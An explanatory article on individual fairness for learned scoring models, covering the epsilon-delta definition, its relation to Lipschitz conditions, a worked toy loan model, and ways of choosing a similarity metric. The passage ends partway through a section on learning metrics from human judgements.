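# Individual fairness as a worst-case property of a learned model: the epsilon-delta definition, its relation to adversarial robustness, and why it is hard to check

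## Background: treating similar people similarly

Individual fairness requires that two people who are similar in the respects that matter for a decision receive similar outcomes. Computer scientists apply it mostly to machine-learning models that score applicants, for example for a loan or a job. The epsilon-delta version defines "similar" with two numbers. The first, ε (epsilon), sets how close two applicants must be to count as similar, and the second, δ (delta), sets how far apart their outcomes may then be. The requirement covers every possible pair of applicants, so a single pair of similar applicants with outcomes more than δ apart violates it, even if the model does well on average. Checking that a neural network meets the requirement is much harder than stating it.

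### The like-cases principle

The idea of treating similar people similarly goes back at least to Aristotle, who wrote in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that quarrels over distribution arise when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. He considered a distribution just when two people's shares stand in the same ratio as the people themselves. Philosophers usually shorten this to "treat like cases alike". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) calls it the formal equality principle and reports a dispute about why anyone should accept it. Some authors take it as a rule of rationality, since treating equal cases unequally without a reason is inconsistent. Others take it as a moral demand that anyone who treats two people differently justify it to them by objective features of their situation.

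The formal principle is empty until someone specifies which features make two cases alike, according to the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Aristotle recognized this problem. He wrote that everyone agrees awards should follow merit, but supporters of democracy identify merit with free status, supporters of oligarchy with wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy with excellence. Similarly, a lender who thinks only income matters and a lender who also counts years in the job can both follow the principle and reach opposite decisions about the same two applicants.

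Some critics conclude that the maxim has no content. Johnson and Jordan (2025), in *Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike?*, disagree. They formalized the maxim and derived from it both Aristotle's proportionality and the principle of integrity that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended. They object instead that the maxim, taken strictly, settles far more cases than anyone would want. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives an example from earlier work by the same pair. If likeness is measured as distance, the maxim forbids sharp cut-offs such as a minimum driving age, because someone one day short of that age is almost exactly like someone who has just reached it.

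### Models that score applicants

The like-cases principle has little to do with some algorithms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates algorithms that help to allocate benefits and burdens, such as a bank's tool for deciding who gets a loan, from algorithms that translate text or drive a car. Most of the fairness literature concerns allocation. European law picks out much the same uses. Annex III of the EU's *AI Act* covers systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness and systems that public authorities use to decide who may receive or keep essential benefits. Employment is another of the annex's eight areas, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The Act treats systems for the listed purposes as high-risk. The rules for them apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's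 *AI Act* (2025) timeline, because a 2026 amendment postponed the original deadline.

In all these settings, a learned model is a function f that takes a description of a person and returns an output. It is "learned" because a training procedure determines the rule, rather than a person writing it by hand. The model's makers choose a family of functions with many adjustable numbers, and the procedure tunes those numbers until the outputs fit past records, such as records of which borrowers repaid. After training, the function is fixed, and the question of whether it is fair has an answer whether or not the training data were good.

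Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, points out that a trained model returns the same output whenever it receives the same input. Two loan officers may decide the same file differently, and one officer may change her decision a week later, but a model will give the same output at least until its owner replaces it with a newer version. If "like cases" meant "cases with identical descriptions", nearly every model would treat like cases alike. The principle therefore only constrains how a model treats people whose descriptions differ, either slightly or in ways that should not count.

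The input space, X, is the set of all descriptions the model could receive, whether or not anyone in the data fits them. It is usually much larger than the dataset. An application form with twenty yes-or-no questions has 2²⁰ possible combinations of answers, a little over a million, and a lender with 10,000 past customers has seen less than 1% of them. The model also produces an output for every combination the lender hasn't seen. If the form also asks for income or debt, and the model treats these as real numbers, X is infinite.

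An output is either a score or a label. A score is a number, often a probability between 0 and 1. A label is the yes-or-no decision that someone makes from the score, usually by approving everyone at or above a threshold. Scores and labels need different standards of correctness. A score of 0.7 can be accurate if seven in ten of the applicants who receive it repay, even though a given applicant among them defaults. With a label, the lender commits to approving or denying each applicant individually.

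A protected attribute is a feature, such as sex or race, that is not supposed to affect the outcome. Removing it from a model's inputs does not guarantee that it has no effect, because the model can pick up the same information from other features, sometimes without anyone's knowledge. A postcode may reveal a good deal about race, for example, and a long browsing history may reveal almost anything. Researchers therefore test a model's outputs for unfairness as well as checking its list of inputs.

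### Averages over groups, and pairs of people

The older way to test a model for fairness is to compare groups. Binns dates the first such measures in machine learning to the mid-2000s, when the field was called discrimination-aware data mining. The simplest, statistical parity, requires the model to approve the same proportion of each protected group. Other measures compare error rates, or check whether a given score corresponds to the same actual outcome rate in each group.

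These measures can conflict, as a 2016 dispute over COMPAS showed. Many American courts use COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and it does not take race as an input. Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, which the tool's defenders took as proof that it was fair. But among defendants who did not reoffend, the Black ones were much more likely to have had a high-risk score, which the news organisation ProPublica took as proof that it was unfair. Computer scientists then showed that when groups reoffend at different rates, a tool cannot in general meet both standards unless its predictions are perfect.

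Group measures are all averages, so they can come out right even when a particular person is treated badly. *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (Mendez and Kampik, 2025) gives an example in which six people apply for a loan. Three of them belong to a protected group, which should make no difference, and four have an attribute that is essential to deciding who should get the loan.

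| Applicant | In the protected group? | Has the relevant attribute? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | approved |
| B | no | yes | approved |
| C | no | yes | refused |
| D | yes | no | refused |
| E | yes | yes | approved |
| F | yes | yes | approved |

The lender approves two out of three people in each group, so statistical parity holds exactly. But C is denied a loan while B, E and F, who match C on the only attribute that should matter, are approved. D is also denied, while A, who lacks that attribute too, is approved. Comparing approval rates between the groups reveals neither problem. Individual fairness instead compares pairs of similar people, such as C and B or D and A.

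The two kinds of fairness can be compatible. If the lender refuses A and approves C, everyone with the relevant attribute gets the loan, nobody without it does, and the approval rate is still two in three in both groups. This works because the attribute is equally common in both groups. If only one member of the protected group had it, treating like applicants alike would produce approval rates of two in three and one in three, and raising the lower rate would mean approving someone while refusing a person just like them. Much of the technical literature treats this tension as fundamental. Binns argues that the underlying principles do not clash, and that the two measures conflict only because people apply them without saying where they think the unfairness in a given setting comes from. For example, an employer who believes that past discrimination has depressed one group's measured qualifications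 has a reason to doubt that two candidates with equal scores are really alike.

Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt, Toniann Pitassi, Omer Reingold and Richard Zemel gave the maxim a mathematical form in *Fairness Through Awareness*, posted online in April 2011 and published at a conference in January 2012. They had in mind an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments, which a credit card company used to decide which card to show each visitor. They worried that such a system could steer members of minorities towards worse offers, and they thought statistical parity too weak to prevent it. In one of their examples, a firm that has to show auditors enough interviews with minority candidates meets the target but takes little care to invite the strongest ones, so some strong candidates never get an interview. The invited candidates do poorly, and the firm then has a record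 that seems to justify not hiring from that group.

As a remedy, they assumed a similarity metric, a function that gives the distance between any two people for the task at hand, and required that their outcomes differ by no more than that distance. Fleisher illustrates the rule with two college applicants who have similar grades and test scores and come from the same school. One comes from a less wealthy family, but the metric ignores this, and the distance between them is 0.01. A model trained on past admissions gives one a score of 0.9 and the other 0.7, a gap twenty times larger than the rule allows.

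Fleisher also shows that the rule guarantees little on its own. A system that recommends rejecting every college applicant satisfies the rule because it treats everyone the same, yet the students who would have done well have good grounds for complaint. Raising everyone's predicted risk of reoffending by the same amount also satisfies it. He concludes that individual fairness cannot serve as the definition of fairness and should be one of several tools for finding and reducing bias. That seems right, and the rule is still useful because when a model violates it, somebody has to explain why two particular people were treated differently.

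### A toy loan model

A small invented model makes it possible to follow the later arguments with actual numbers. It takes two inputs. The first, x, is the applicant's repayment capacity on a scale from 0 to 1. The second, a, is a protected attribute with the value 0 or 1. The score is

f(x, a) = 0.2 + 12·ReLU(x − 0.50) − 12·ReLU(x − 0.55) + 0.05a

where ReLU(z), short for "rectified linear unit", is the larger of z and 0. It turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones as they are. Many neural networks consist of large numbers of such units with linear steps between them, and this model has only two. The lender approves an application when the score is 0.5 or more.

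When a = 0, the score is 0.2 for x up to 0.50, because both ReLU terms are zero. Above 0.50 the first term becomes active, and the score rises by 0.12 for every 0.01 increase in repayment capacity x. Above 0.55 the second term, which has the opposite sign, cancels any further increase, so the score stays at 0.8 up to x = 1. Setting a = 1 raises the score by 0.05 at every x.

| Repayment capacity x | Score when a = 0 | Score when a = 1 |
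|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Each applicant is a pair (x, a), where x is repayment capacity, between 0 and 1, and a is the protected attribute, equal to 0 or 1. The input space X consists of all such pairs and can be pictured as two parallel line segments, one for each value of a. The distance between applicants (x, a) and (x', a') is |x − x'|, the difference in their repayment capacity. This distance does not depend on a, so two applicants with the same capacity are at distance zero even if their protected attributes differ.

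## The definition: from a Lipschitz condition to epsilon and delta

The rule that Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 applies to classifiers that decide by lottery. They write V for the set of people and A for the set of possible outcomes, such as "approve" and "refuse". A classifier M gives each person x a probability distribution M(x) over the outcomes, and the decision-maker then draws x's outcome at random from it. The classifier is fair if

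D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every x and y in V

where d is the similarity metric and D is the distance between the two people's lotteries. They ask little of d. It must be symmetric and never negative, and everyone must be at distance zero from themselves. Two different people may also be at distance zero.

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if the distance between two outputs is never more than L times the distance between the inputs. For a function on a line, L limits how steep the graph can be. The 2012 condition has L = 1, but this is only a choice of units, since any other constant can be included in d by multiplying d by it. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) keeps ordinary geometric distance and writes the constant explicitly.

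### Two ways to compare lotteries

The simpler choice for D is total variation, which is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute difference between the two people's probabilities. If one applicant has a 70% chance of approval and another has 60%, their probabilities differ by 0.1 for approval and 0.1 for denial, so the total variation is half of 0.2, or 0.1. With only two outcomes, total variation always equals the absolute difference in approval probability, and *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) uses it in this form.

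Total variation never exceeds 1, so the metric has to put very different people at a distance close to 1 and similar people close to 0. Dwork and colleagues regard this as a weakness and offer an alternative, D∞. For each outcome, the ratio is the larger of the two people's probabilities divided by the smaller, and D∞ is the logarithm of the largest ratio. D∞ has no upper limit, so very different people can be at a distance far above 1, where the condition hardly constrains their outcomes.

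The two measures differ most for rare outcomes. Approval chances of 50% and 51% are 0.01 apart in total variation and about 0.02 apart in D∞. Chances of 1% and 2% are also 0.01 apart in total variation, but about 0.69 apart in D∞, because one is double the other. D∞ is never smaller than total variation, so using it makes the condition stricter for a given metric.

### The best fair classifier for a finite set of people

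Treating everyone identically always satisfies the condition, so fairness alone does not determine which classifier to use. Dwork and colleagues therefore add a loss function, which measures how undesirable it is for the decision-maker to assign a given outcome to a given person. The task is then to choose each person's outcome probabilities to minimize the average expected loss, subject to every pair of people satisfying the fairness condition.

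For a finite set of people, this is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The unknowns are the probabilities, and the expected loss is a weighted sum of them. The fairness condition can be written as linear inequalities. For example, with two outcomes and total variation, |p − q| ≤ d means that p − q ≤ d and q − p ≤ d.

Suppose a lender expects to earn 100 by lending to Ana and to lose 60 by lending to Ben, and the metric puts them 0.1 apart. Without the fairness condition, the lender approves Ana, refuses Ben and earns 100. With the condition, their probabilities of approval can differ by at most 0.1, so the lender does best by approving Ana with probability 1 and Ben with probability 0.9, which earns 100 − 54 = 46 on average. If lending to Ben would lose 150 instead, the best fair policy is to refuse Ben and approve Ana with probability 0.1,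 which earns 10 on average. The metric is the same in both cases, but the best fair policy changes because the expected loss from lending to Ben does.

The program needs a constraint for every pair of people. A lender with 10,000 customers has about 50 million pairs, which is a large but finite number. Dwork and colleagues note that their V contains only people who actually exist, not every description that someone could encode. The solution is a list of probabilities for those people, and Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that extending it to anyone else is a further problem. A learned model already has an output for every possible description, so the question is whether the condition holds across the whole input space X.

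### Two thresholds

John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, asked that question about models that someone had already trained. They start from a distance d on inputs, a distance D on outputs, and two thresholds, ε and δ, neither of them negative. A model is fair if any two inputs at distance at most ε have outputs at distance at most δ. They credit this definition to the 2012 paper, although the condition there has no thresholds. Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, restated it with the absolute difference as the output distance:

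for all x, x' in X: if d(x, x') ≤ ε, then |f(x) − f(x')| ≤ δ

For a classifier, f(x) is the score, meaning the probability that the model assigns to a class. The epsilon-delta definition is now a common way to pose the problem. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes verification as a search for two similar individuals whose outcomes differ by more than a tolerance.

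When a model outputs a probability of approval and there are two outcomes, the left-hand side of the 2012 condition under total variation is also |f(x) − f(x')|. The two definitions then differ in their upper bound on this quantity, which grows with the distance between the two people in the 2012 condition but is δ for every pair up to distance ε in the epsilon-delta condition. The epsilon-delta condition sets no direct limit for pairs further apart.

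A practical advantage of the epsilon-delta condition is that it only requires knowing whether two applicants count as similar, not whether they are 0.3 or 0.4 apart. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022), a system for verifying and training neural networks, uses only this yes-or-no judgement. John and colleagues likewise give each group of features its own threshold and count two inputs as similar if no feature differs by more than its threshold. In their experiments, protected attributes may differ by any amount and all other features must match exactly.

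The names ε and δ come from calculus, where a function is continuous at a point if, for every output tolerance ε, there is an input distance δ within which the output stays within ε of its value at that point. The fairness condition swaps the symbols, using ε for inputs and δ for outputs, and both are fixed in advance. A model whose score jumps can therefore be fair, as long as no jump is larger than δ.

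### The worst-case gap

For a given ε, the natural quantity to look at is the largest output difference between any two similar inputs:

δmax(ε) = the maximum of |f(x) − f(x')| over all x, x' in X with d(x, x') ≤ ε

The model is fair at (ε, δ) exactly when δmax(ε) ≤ δ. Benussi and colleagues define certification as computing δmax(ε), which is a hard optimisation problem for a real network. Increasing ε can only add pairs to the comparison, so δmax(ε) never decreases. Mathematicians have long called this quantity the "modulus of continuity". *A submetric characterization of Rolewicz's property (β)* (2021) defines it as a supremum, which also covers functions for which no pair attains the maximum.

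For the toy loan model, a few lines of algebra are enough. Write the score as g(x) + 0.05a, where g is the part that depends on repayment capacity alone. It climbs from 0.2 to 0.8 with slope 12 and is flat everywhere else. If two applicants' capacities differ by at most ε, their values of g differ by at most 12ε, because of the slope, and by at most 0.6, because that is the whole range of g. The protected attribute can add another 0.05. Hence

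δmax(ε) ≤ min(12ε, 0.6) + 0.05

For every ε, some pair of applicants reaches this limit, so the two sides are equal. For ε up to 0.05, one such pair is an applicant at the bottom of the slope with a = 0 and an applicant with a = 1 whose capacity is higher by ε.

| ε | One applicant (x, a) and score | The other applicant (x, a) and score | δmax(ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0): 0.20 | (0.50, 1): 0.25 | 0.05 |
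| 0.01 | (0.50, 0): 0.20 | (0.51, 1): 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 0.02 | (0.50, 0): 0.20 | (0.52, 1): 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 0.05 | (0.50, 0): 0.20 | (0.55, 1): 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 0.10 | (0.50, 0): 0.20 | (0.55, 1): 0.85 | 0.65 |

The model is fair at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.2, since 0.17 is less than 0.2. It is unfair at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.15, and at ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.2. With δ fixed at 0.2, the largest ε at which it is fair is 0.0125.

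### How the two conditions are related

The epsilon-delta condition, which Benussi and colleagues call "a slight variation on the Lipschitz property", has a similar formula to the Lipschitz condition, but a model can satisfy either one and fail the other.

If f is Lipschitz with constant L, then it is fair at (ε, Lε) for every ε, because the outputs for any two inputs x and x' at distance at most ε differ by at most L·d(x, x') ≤ Lε. It is therefore fair at any (ε, δ) with δ ≥ Lε, but may fail when δ is smaller. For example, f(x) = x has L = 1 but fails at ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.1.

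Conversely, if f is fair at (ε, Lε) for every ε, then it satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant L. For any two inputs, setting ε equal to the distance between them shows that their outputs differ by at most L times that distance. The Lipschitz condition is therefore equivalent to infinitely many epsilon-delta conditions, one for each ε.

A single epsilon-delta condition is much weaker than a Lipschitz condition. A lender might score applicants by rounding their repayment capacity down to the nearest tenth. Two applicants whose capacities differ by at most 0.1 then get either the same score or scores 0.1 apart, so the model is fair at (0.1, 0.1). But applicants at 0.2999 and 0.3000 also get scores 0.1 apart, which is a thousand times the difference in their capacities. Pairs closer together on either side of 0.3 give larger ratios, with no upper limit, so the model is not Lipschitz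 for any constant L.

**Chains of similar applicants.** A single (ε, δ) pair does have consequences for people who are more than ε apart, provided that there are enough possible applicants between them. Let ε be greater than zero, and take two inputs x and x' at a distance r, also greater than zero. Write n for r/ε rounded up to a whole number, ⌈r/ε⌉. Suppose X contains a chain of inputs z₀, z₁, …, zₙ that starts at x, ends at x' and never moves by more than ε in one step. Each step changes the output by at most δ, so

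|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ |f(z₀) − f(z₁)| + … + |f(zₙ₋₁) − f(zₙ)| ≤ nδ = ⌈r/ε⌉·δ

Without further assumptions, this bound is the best possible, because the lender with the bands attains it. Applicants at 0.29 and 0.40 are 0.11 apart, so getting from one to the other takes two steps of at most 0.1. Their scores are 0.2 and 0.4, which differ by the most that two steps allow.

In the toy model such chains always exist, since every repayment capacity between 0 and 1 is a possible input and changing the protected attribute adds no distance. But the bound is often loose. At ε = 0.01 the worst-case gap is 0.17, so the chain argument gives a bound of 5 × 0.17 = 0.85 on the score difference between applicants 0.05 apart. The true maximum is 0.65, because the bound includes the effect of the protected attribute five times, while the attribute contributes only once to the difference between two applicants. For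 applicants 0.3 apart the bound is 5.1, which is useless for a score between 0 and 1.

Rounding r/ε up adds less than 1 to it, so the bound implies that outputs differ by at most (δ/ε)·r + δ. For inputs at least ε apart, this is at most 2δ/ε times their distance. The epsilon-delta condition therefore gives something like a Lipschitz condition for these inputs, but not for inputs closer together. *A submetric characterization of Rolewicz's property (β)* states the general fact for spaces that contain a point at every fraction of the way between any two points.

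Many application forms have no such points. Suppose a form has twenty yes-or-no questions and the distance between two forms is the number of answers that differ. With ε = 0.5, no two different forms are similar, so every model is fair, even at δ = 0. With ε = 1, forms that differ in k answers are k steps apart, so a fair model's outputs on them can differ by at most kδ. This argument requires every form along the way to be a valid input, so the chain can't pass through combinations of answers that X excludes, such as being retired and under 18.

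The metric may put two different people at distance zero, as the toy metric does with applicants who differ only in the protected attribute. The Lipschitz condition then requires |f(x) − f(x')| ≤ L·0 = 0, so both must get the same score, whatever L is. The epsilon-delta condition treats them like any other similar pair and lets their scores differ by up to δ. The toy model adds 0.05 to the score of every applicant with a = 1, so it violates the Lipschitz condition for every L, but it satisfies the epsilon-delta condition at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.2.

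This is the most serious difference between the two definitions, because the people the metric puts at distance zero are usually those anti-discrimination rules are meant to protect. A model that ignores repayment capacity and gives everyone the score 0.4 + 0.2a is fair at δ = 0.2 for every ε. If the lender approves scores of 0.5 or more, everyone with a = 1 gets a loan and nobody with a = 0 does.

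### Choosing ε and δ

John and colleagues leave the choice of input thresholds to domain experts. For models that output a label, they set δ = 0, so similar people must get the same label. For models that predict a number, they choose δ according to the scale of that number.

The value of ε is meaningful only relative to the metric. If the lender measures repayment capacity from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.01 becomes an ε of 1 and the condition is unchanged. Measurement error is one reasonable basis for choosing ε. If the lender can estimate repayment capacity only to within 0.01, it cannot reliably distinguish two applicants who are 0.01 apart, so ε should be at least that large.

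The choice of δ should depend on how the score affects the applicant. Suppose the lender uses the score to set an interest rate, and the rate falls by ten percentage points as the score goes from 0 to 1. A δ of 0.2 then allows similar borrowers to pay rates two points apart, which most of them would notice. If the lender compares the score with a threshold, even a small difference in score can lead to one applicant being approved and a similar one refused. Benussi and colleagues point out that when the threshold is 0.5, a gap of more than 0.5 always leads to different decisions. An absolute tolerance can also be too loose where approvals are rare. With δ = 0.01, one applicant may have a 1% chance of approval and a similar applicant 2%, which is a large difference under D∞.

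The two thresholds also have to be chosen together, because they jointly limit the range of a fair model's scores. In the toy input space, the most distant applicants are 1 apart, so at ε = 0.01 a chain of 100 steps joins them. If δ is 0.005, the scores of any fair model span at most 0.5, however strong the evidence that some applicants will repay and others won't. If δ is zero, everyone must get the same score. John and colleagues can use δ = 0 in their experiments because similar applicants must match on everything except the protected attributes, so no chain of similar applicants leads from a poor credit record to a good one.

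### The whole curve

No single choice of ε and δ is obviously right, so it is better to report δmax(ε) for many values of ε. Benussi and colleagues similarly write that the two parameters make it necessary to analyse a model over a range of settings. In their experiments, they varied ε from 0.01 to 0.25 and plotted an upper bound on δmax against ε.

Three models on the toy input space show how much a single test can miss. The first is the original toy model. The second assigns the score 0.4 + 0.2a, which depends only on the protected attribute. The third assigns 0.2 + 0.6x, which depends only on repayment capacity and rises gently with it.

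| Model | δmax(0) | δmax(0.01) | δmax(0.05) | δmax(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 + 0.2a | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 + 0.6x | 0 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.60 |

All three models pass at (0.01, 0.2). At (0.05, 0.2) the toy model fails, but the model that uses only the protected attribute still passes. The ε = 0 column shows that model's dependence on the protected attribute, because inputs at distance zero can differ only in features the metric ignores. How much the values increase from left to right shows how sensitive the score is to the features the metric counts, and the value at the largest distance is the full range of the model's scores.

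The smallest valid Lipschitz constant L is the slope of the lowest straight line through the origin that stays on or above the same curve. For 0.2 + 0.6x, that slope is 0.6. The toy model has no such line because its curve starts at 0.05. Without the term 0.05a, the curve would start at zero and L would be 12.

A regulator who wants a simple test could limit the curve at two points instead of one, for example δmax(0) ≤ 0.01 and δmax(0.01) ≤ 0.2. The first limit would exclude both models that use the protected attribute, and the second would still let the score vary with repayment capacity.

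### A Lipschitz condition with slack

Another option is to keep the Lipschitz condition and add a constant to it. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, call a model (d, τ)-metric fair if

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ d(x, x') + τ for every x and x' in X

where τ (tau) is a small constant. They note that the 2012 definition corresponds to τ = 0. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, also allow a multiplier, so that the right-hand side becomes α·d(x, x') + β. The toy model satisfies this with α = 12 and β = 0.05, and the two numbers separate the effect of repayment capacity from that of the protected attribute.

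Any model that satisfies the condition with slack is fair at (ε, αε + β) for every ε. The chain argument gives a partial converse. Where chains exist, a model that is fair at (ε, δ) satisfies the condition with α = δ/ε and β = δ. For the toy model at (0.01, 0.17), this gives α = 17 and β = 0.17. These values are considerably worse than the true 12 and 0.05 because the argument uses only one point of the curve.

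The condition with slack has the advantage that its allowance grows gradually with distance, whereas the epsilon-delta condition allows a difference of δ up to distance ε and sets no limit beyond that. But the condition with slack requires a metric whose values are meaningful for every pair of people, including very dissimilar ones. Kim and colleagues themselves think that specifying such a metric could be infeasible for a large population. The epsilon-delta condition is more realistic when experts can say which applicants are similar but not how similar they are.

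### Conflicting symbols

The meanings of ε and δ vary between papers. Khedr and Shoukry write δ for the input thresholds, where John and colleagues write ε. *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (Rothblum and Yona, 2018) uses δ for the probability that the learning procedure fails. In differential privacy, a guarantee that a published statistic reveals little about any one person, ε limits the change in the output. Dwork and colleagues show that this guarantee is a special case of their fairness condition, so both meanings of ε can appear in the same discussion.

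| Work | Pairs that the condition covers | Allowed output difference |
|---|---|---|
| John and colleagues; Benussi and colleagues | distance at most ε, or at most a threshold εⱼ for each group of features | δ |
| Khedr and Shoukry | each feature i differs by at most δᵢ | none: same label |
| Kim and colleagues | all | d(x, x') + τ |
| Wu and colleagues | all | α·d(x, x') + β |
| Rothblum and Yona | all but a share α of randomly drawn pairs | d(x, x') + γ |

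Even the meaning of d varies between papers. *Fairness Under Composition* uses d for the distance between outcomes and a capital 𝒟 for the distance between people, the reverse of the 2012 notation. In Khedr and Shoukry, d is 1 when two people are similar and 0 when they are not, so a larger d means they are more alike.

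## The similarity metric and the moral judgement in it

The epsilon-delta condition takes the metric d as given, but d determines which differences between applicants may affect their scores. Two people who agree about the model, ε and δ can therefore still disagree about whether the model is fair. Choosing d involves most of the moral judgement in individual fairness and much of the practical difficulty.

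### Comparing applicants feature by feature

The simplest metrics look at one feature at a time. In the scheme that John and colleagues use, each feature i has a threshold εᵢ, and two applicants x and x' are similar when

|xᵢ − xᵢ'| ≤ εᵢ for every feature i

Suppose a lender treats two applicants as similar if their incomes differ by at most £1,000 and their lengths of employment by at most one year. An applicant with £30,000 and four years in the job is similar to one with £30,900 and five years, but not to one with £31,100 and four years. An exact match on employment does not make up for the extra £100 of income. If every feature has the same threshold, the rule is a limit on the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest difference between two applicants on any feature.

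If the threshold is infinity for the protected attributes and zero for everything else, two applicants count as similar when they differ only in the protected attributes. Software that tests models for bias, such as THEMIS and AEQUITAS, uses this definition. Its advantage is that nobody needs to decide how much a difference in income matters.

A model that does not receive the protected attribute as an input automatically passes a test that changes only that attribute, even if the model relies on a postcode that reveals the same information. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) reports results for several models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One never changed its prediction when race or gender changed, but its gap in true-positive rates between men and women was still 0.145, compared with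 0.179 for a model trained without regard to fairness.

A weighted ℓp metric adds the differences together, so that closeness on one feature can compensate for distance on another:

d(x, x') = (Σᵢ θᵢ·|xᵢ − xᵢ'|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Benussi and colleagues give protected attributes a weight θᵢ of zero and suggest setting the other weights according to how strongly each feature correlates with the protected ones. The exponent p also affects who counts as similar. If two applicants differ by 0.3 on one feature and 0.4 on another, and both weights are 1, their distance is 0.7 for p = 1 and 0.5 for p = 2. With ε = 0.5, they are similar only when p = 2.

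The choice of units has moral consequences too. Incomes of £20,000 and £30,000 are as far apart as incomes of £120,000 and £130,000 if the metric uses pounds. If it uses the logarithm of income, the first pair is about five times as far apart as the second. The choice of features also matters, because adding one with a positive weight can only increase distances, so fewer pairs are similar at the same ε. A lender could weaken the condition by adding features until hardly any two applicants count as similar.

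### Mahalanobis distance and the sensitive subspace

The Mahalanobis distance lets features interact:

d(x, x') = √((x − x')ᵀ S (x − x'))

S is a symmetric matrix of weights for which the expression under the root is never negative. If only its diagonal entries are nonzero, the distance is the weighted ℓ2 metric. Nonzero off-diagonal entries can let a difference in one feature cancel a difference in another. For example, if the features are monthly income and monthly rent, and S has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the distance is the difference in what two tenants have left after rent. A tenant with an income of £3,000 and a rent of £1,000 is at distance zero from one with an income of £3,500 and a rent of £1,500. A weighted ℓp metric could put these two tenants at distance zero only by ignoring both features.

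Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, use the Mahalanobis distance to deal with features that reveal a protected attribute. They start from correspondence studies, in which investigators change the names on résumés to ones more common in another ethnic group and see whether the response changes. A name is one sensitive feature that an investigator can edit by hand. Their metric extends the idea to any combination of features that predicts the protected attribute. Benussi and colleagues describe the construction in detail:

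1. Train a linear model to predict the protected attribute from the other features. For an attribute with K categories, the model is a softmax regression, which makes the probability of category k proportional to exp(aₖ·x + bₖ). For a continuous attribute, it is an ordinary linear regression.
2. Keep the coefficient vectors a₁, …, a_K. Each one is a direction in the space of features that the model associates with one category of the protected attribute.
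3. If there are several protected attributes, repeat this for each of them and collect all the vectors. The sensitive subspace consists of every combination of these directions.
4. Let P be the matrix that projects onto the sensitive subspace, and set S = I − P, where I is the identity matrix. The metric now discards the part of any difference that lies in the subspace and measures only what remains.

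Take a lender with two features besides sex, namely income and length of unbroken employment, both rescaled to comparable units. Suppose a regression that predicts sex gives them coefficients of 3 and 4. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the sensitive direction is (0.6, 0.8). Working out I − P gives a matrix S with rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), and the metric becomes

d(x, x') = |0.8·(difference in income) − 0.6·(difference in employment)|

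| Difference in income | Difference in employment | Same sex? | Similar under "differs only in sex"? | ℓ2 distance, ignoring sex | Sensitive-subspace distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | no | no | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | yes | no | 1 | 0 |

The last row could describe two men, one of whom earns more and has been employed longer. The metric puts them at distance zero, so a fair model must give them scores within δ of each other, even if income and employment predict repayment very well. The construction is the same whether a feature predicts sex because employers discriminate or for a reason that a lender could legitimately take into account. "Comparable", the term Yurochkin and colleagues use for pairs at a small distance, describes these two men better than "similar".

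The sensitive subspace can also be too large or too small. Each independent direction removes one dimension. If the lender in the example adds race as a protected attribute, and the regression for race gives a different direction, the two directions span the whole plane of income and employment, so every applicant is at distance zero from every other. A linear regression also misses some proxies. If sex depends on whether two yes-or-no answers agree, but on neither answer alone, both coefficients can be zero and the metric removes nothing.

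### Distance in an embedding

Some descriptions have no useful distance between their raw features. Two personal statements can share most of their letters and describe very different people. An embedding φ turns each description into a list of numbers, and the metric compares the lists:

d(x, x') = d̂(φ(x), φ(x'))

where d̂ is a weighted ℓp or Mahalanobis distance. A very simple embedding could map each borrower to the ratio of debt to income. Someone who owes £6,000 on an income of £30,000 is then at distance zero from someone who owes £12,000 on £60,000, since the ratio is 0.2 for both. In practice, φ is often a neural network. Benussi and colleagues test one with ten neurons and acknowledge that such metrics are more flexible but harder to interpret.

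### Learning a metric from human judgements

For most decisions, nobody has written down a metric. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) proposes to recover one by questioning a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field. An arbiter can probably say whether Ana is more like Ben or Carl, but will struggle to put consistent numbers on the distances between them. The procedure therefore relies mostly on comparisons.

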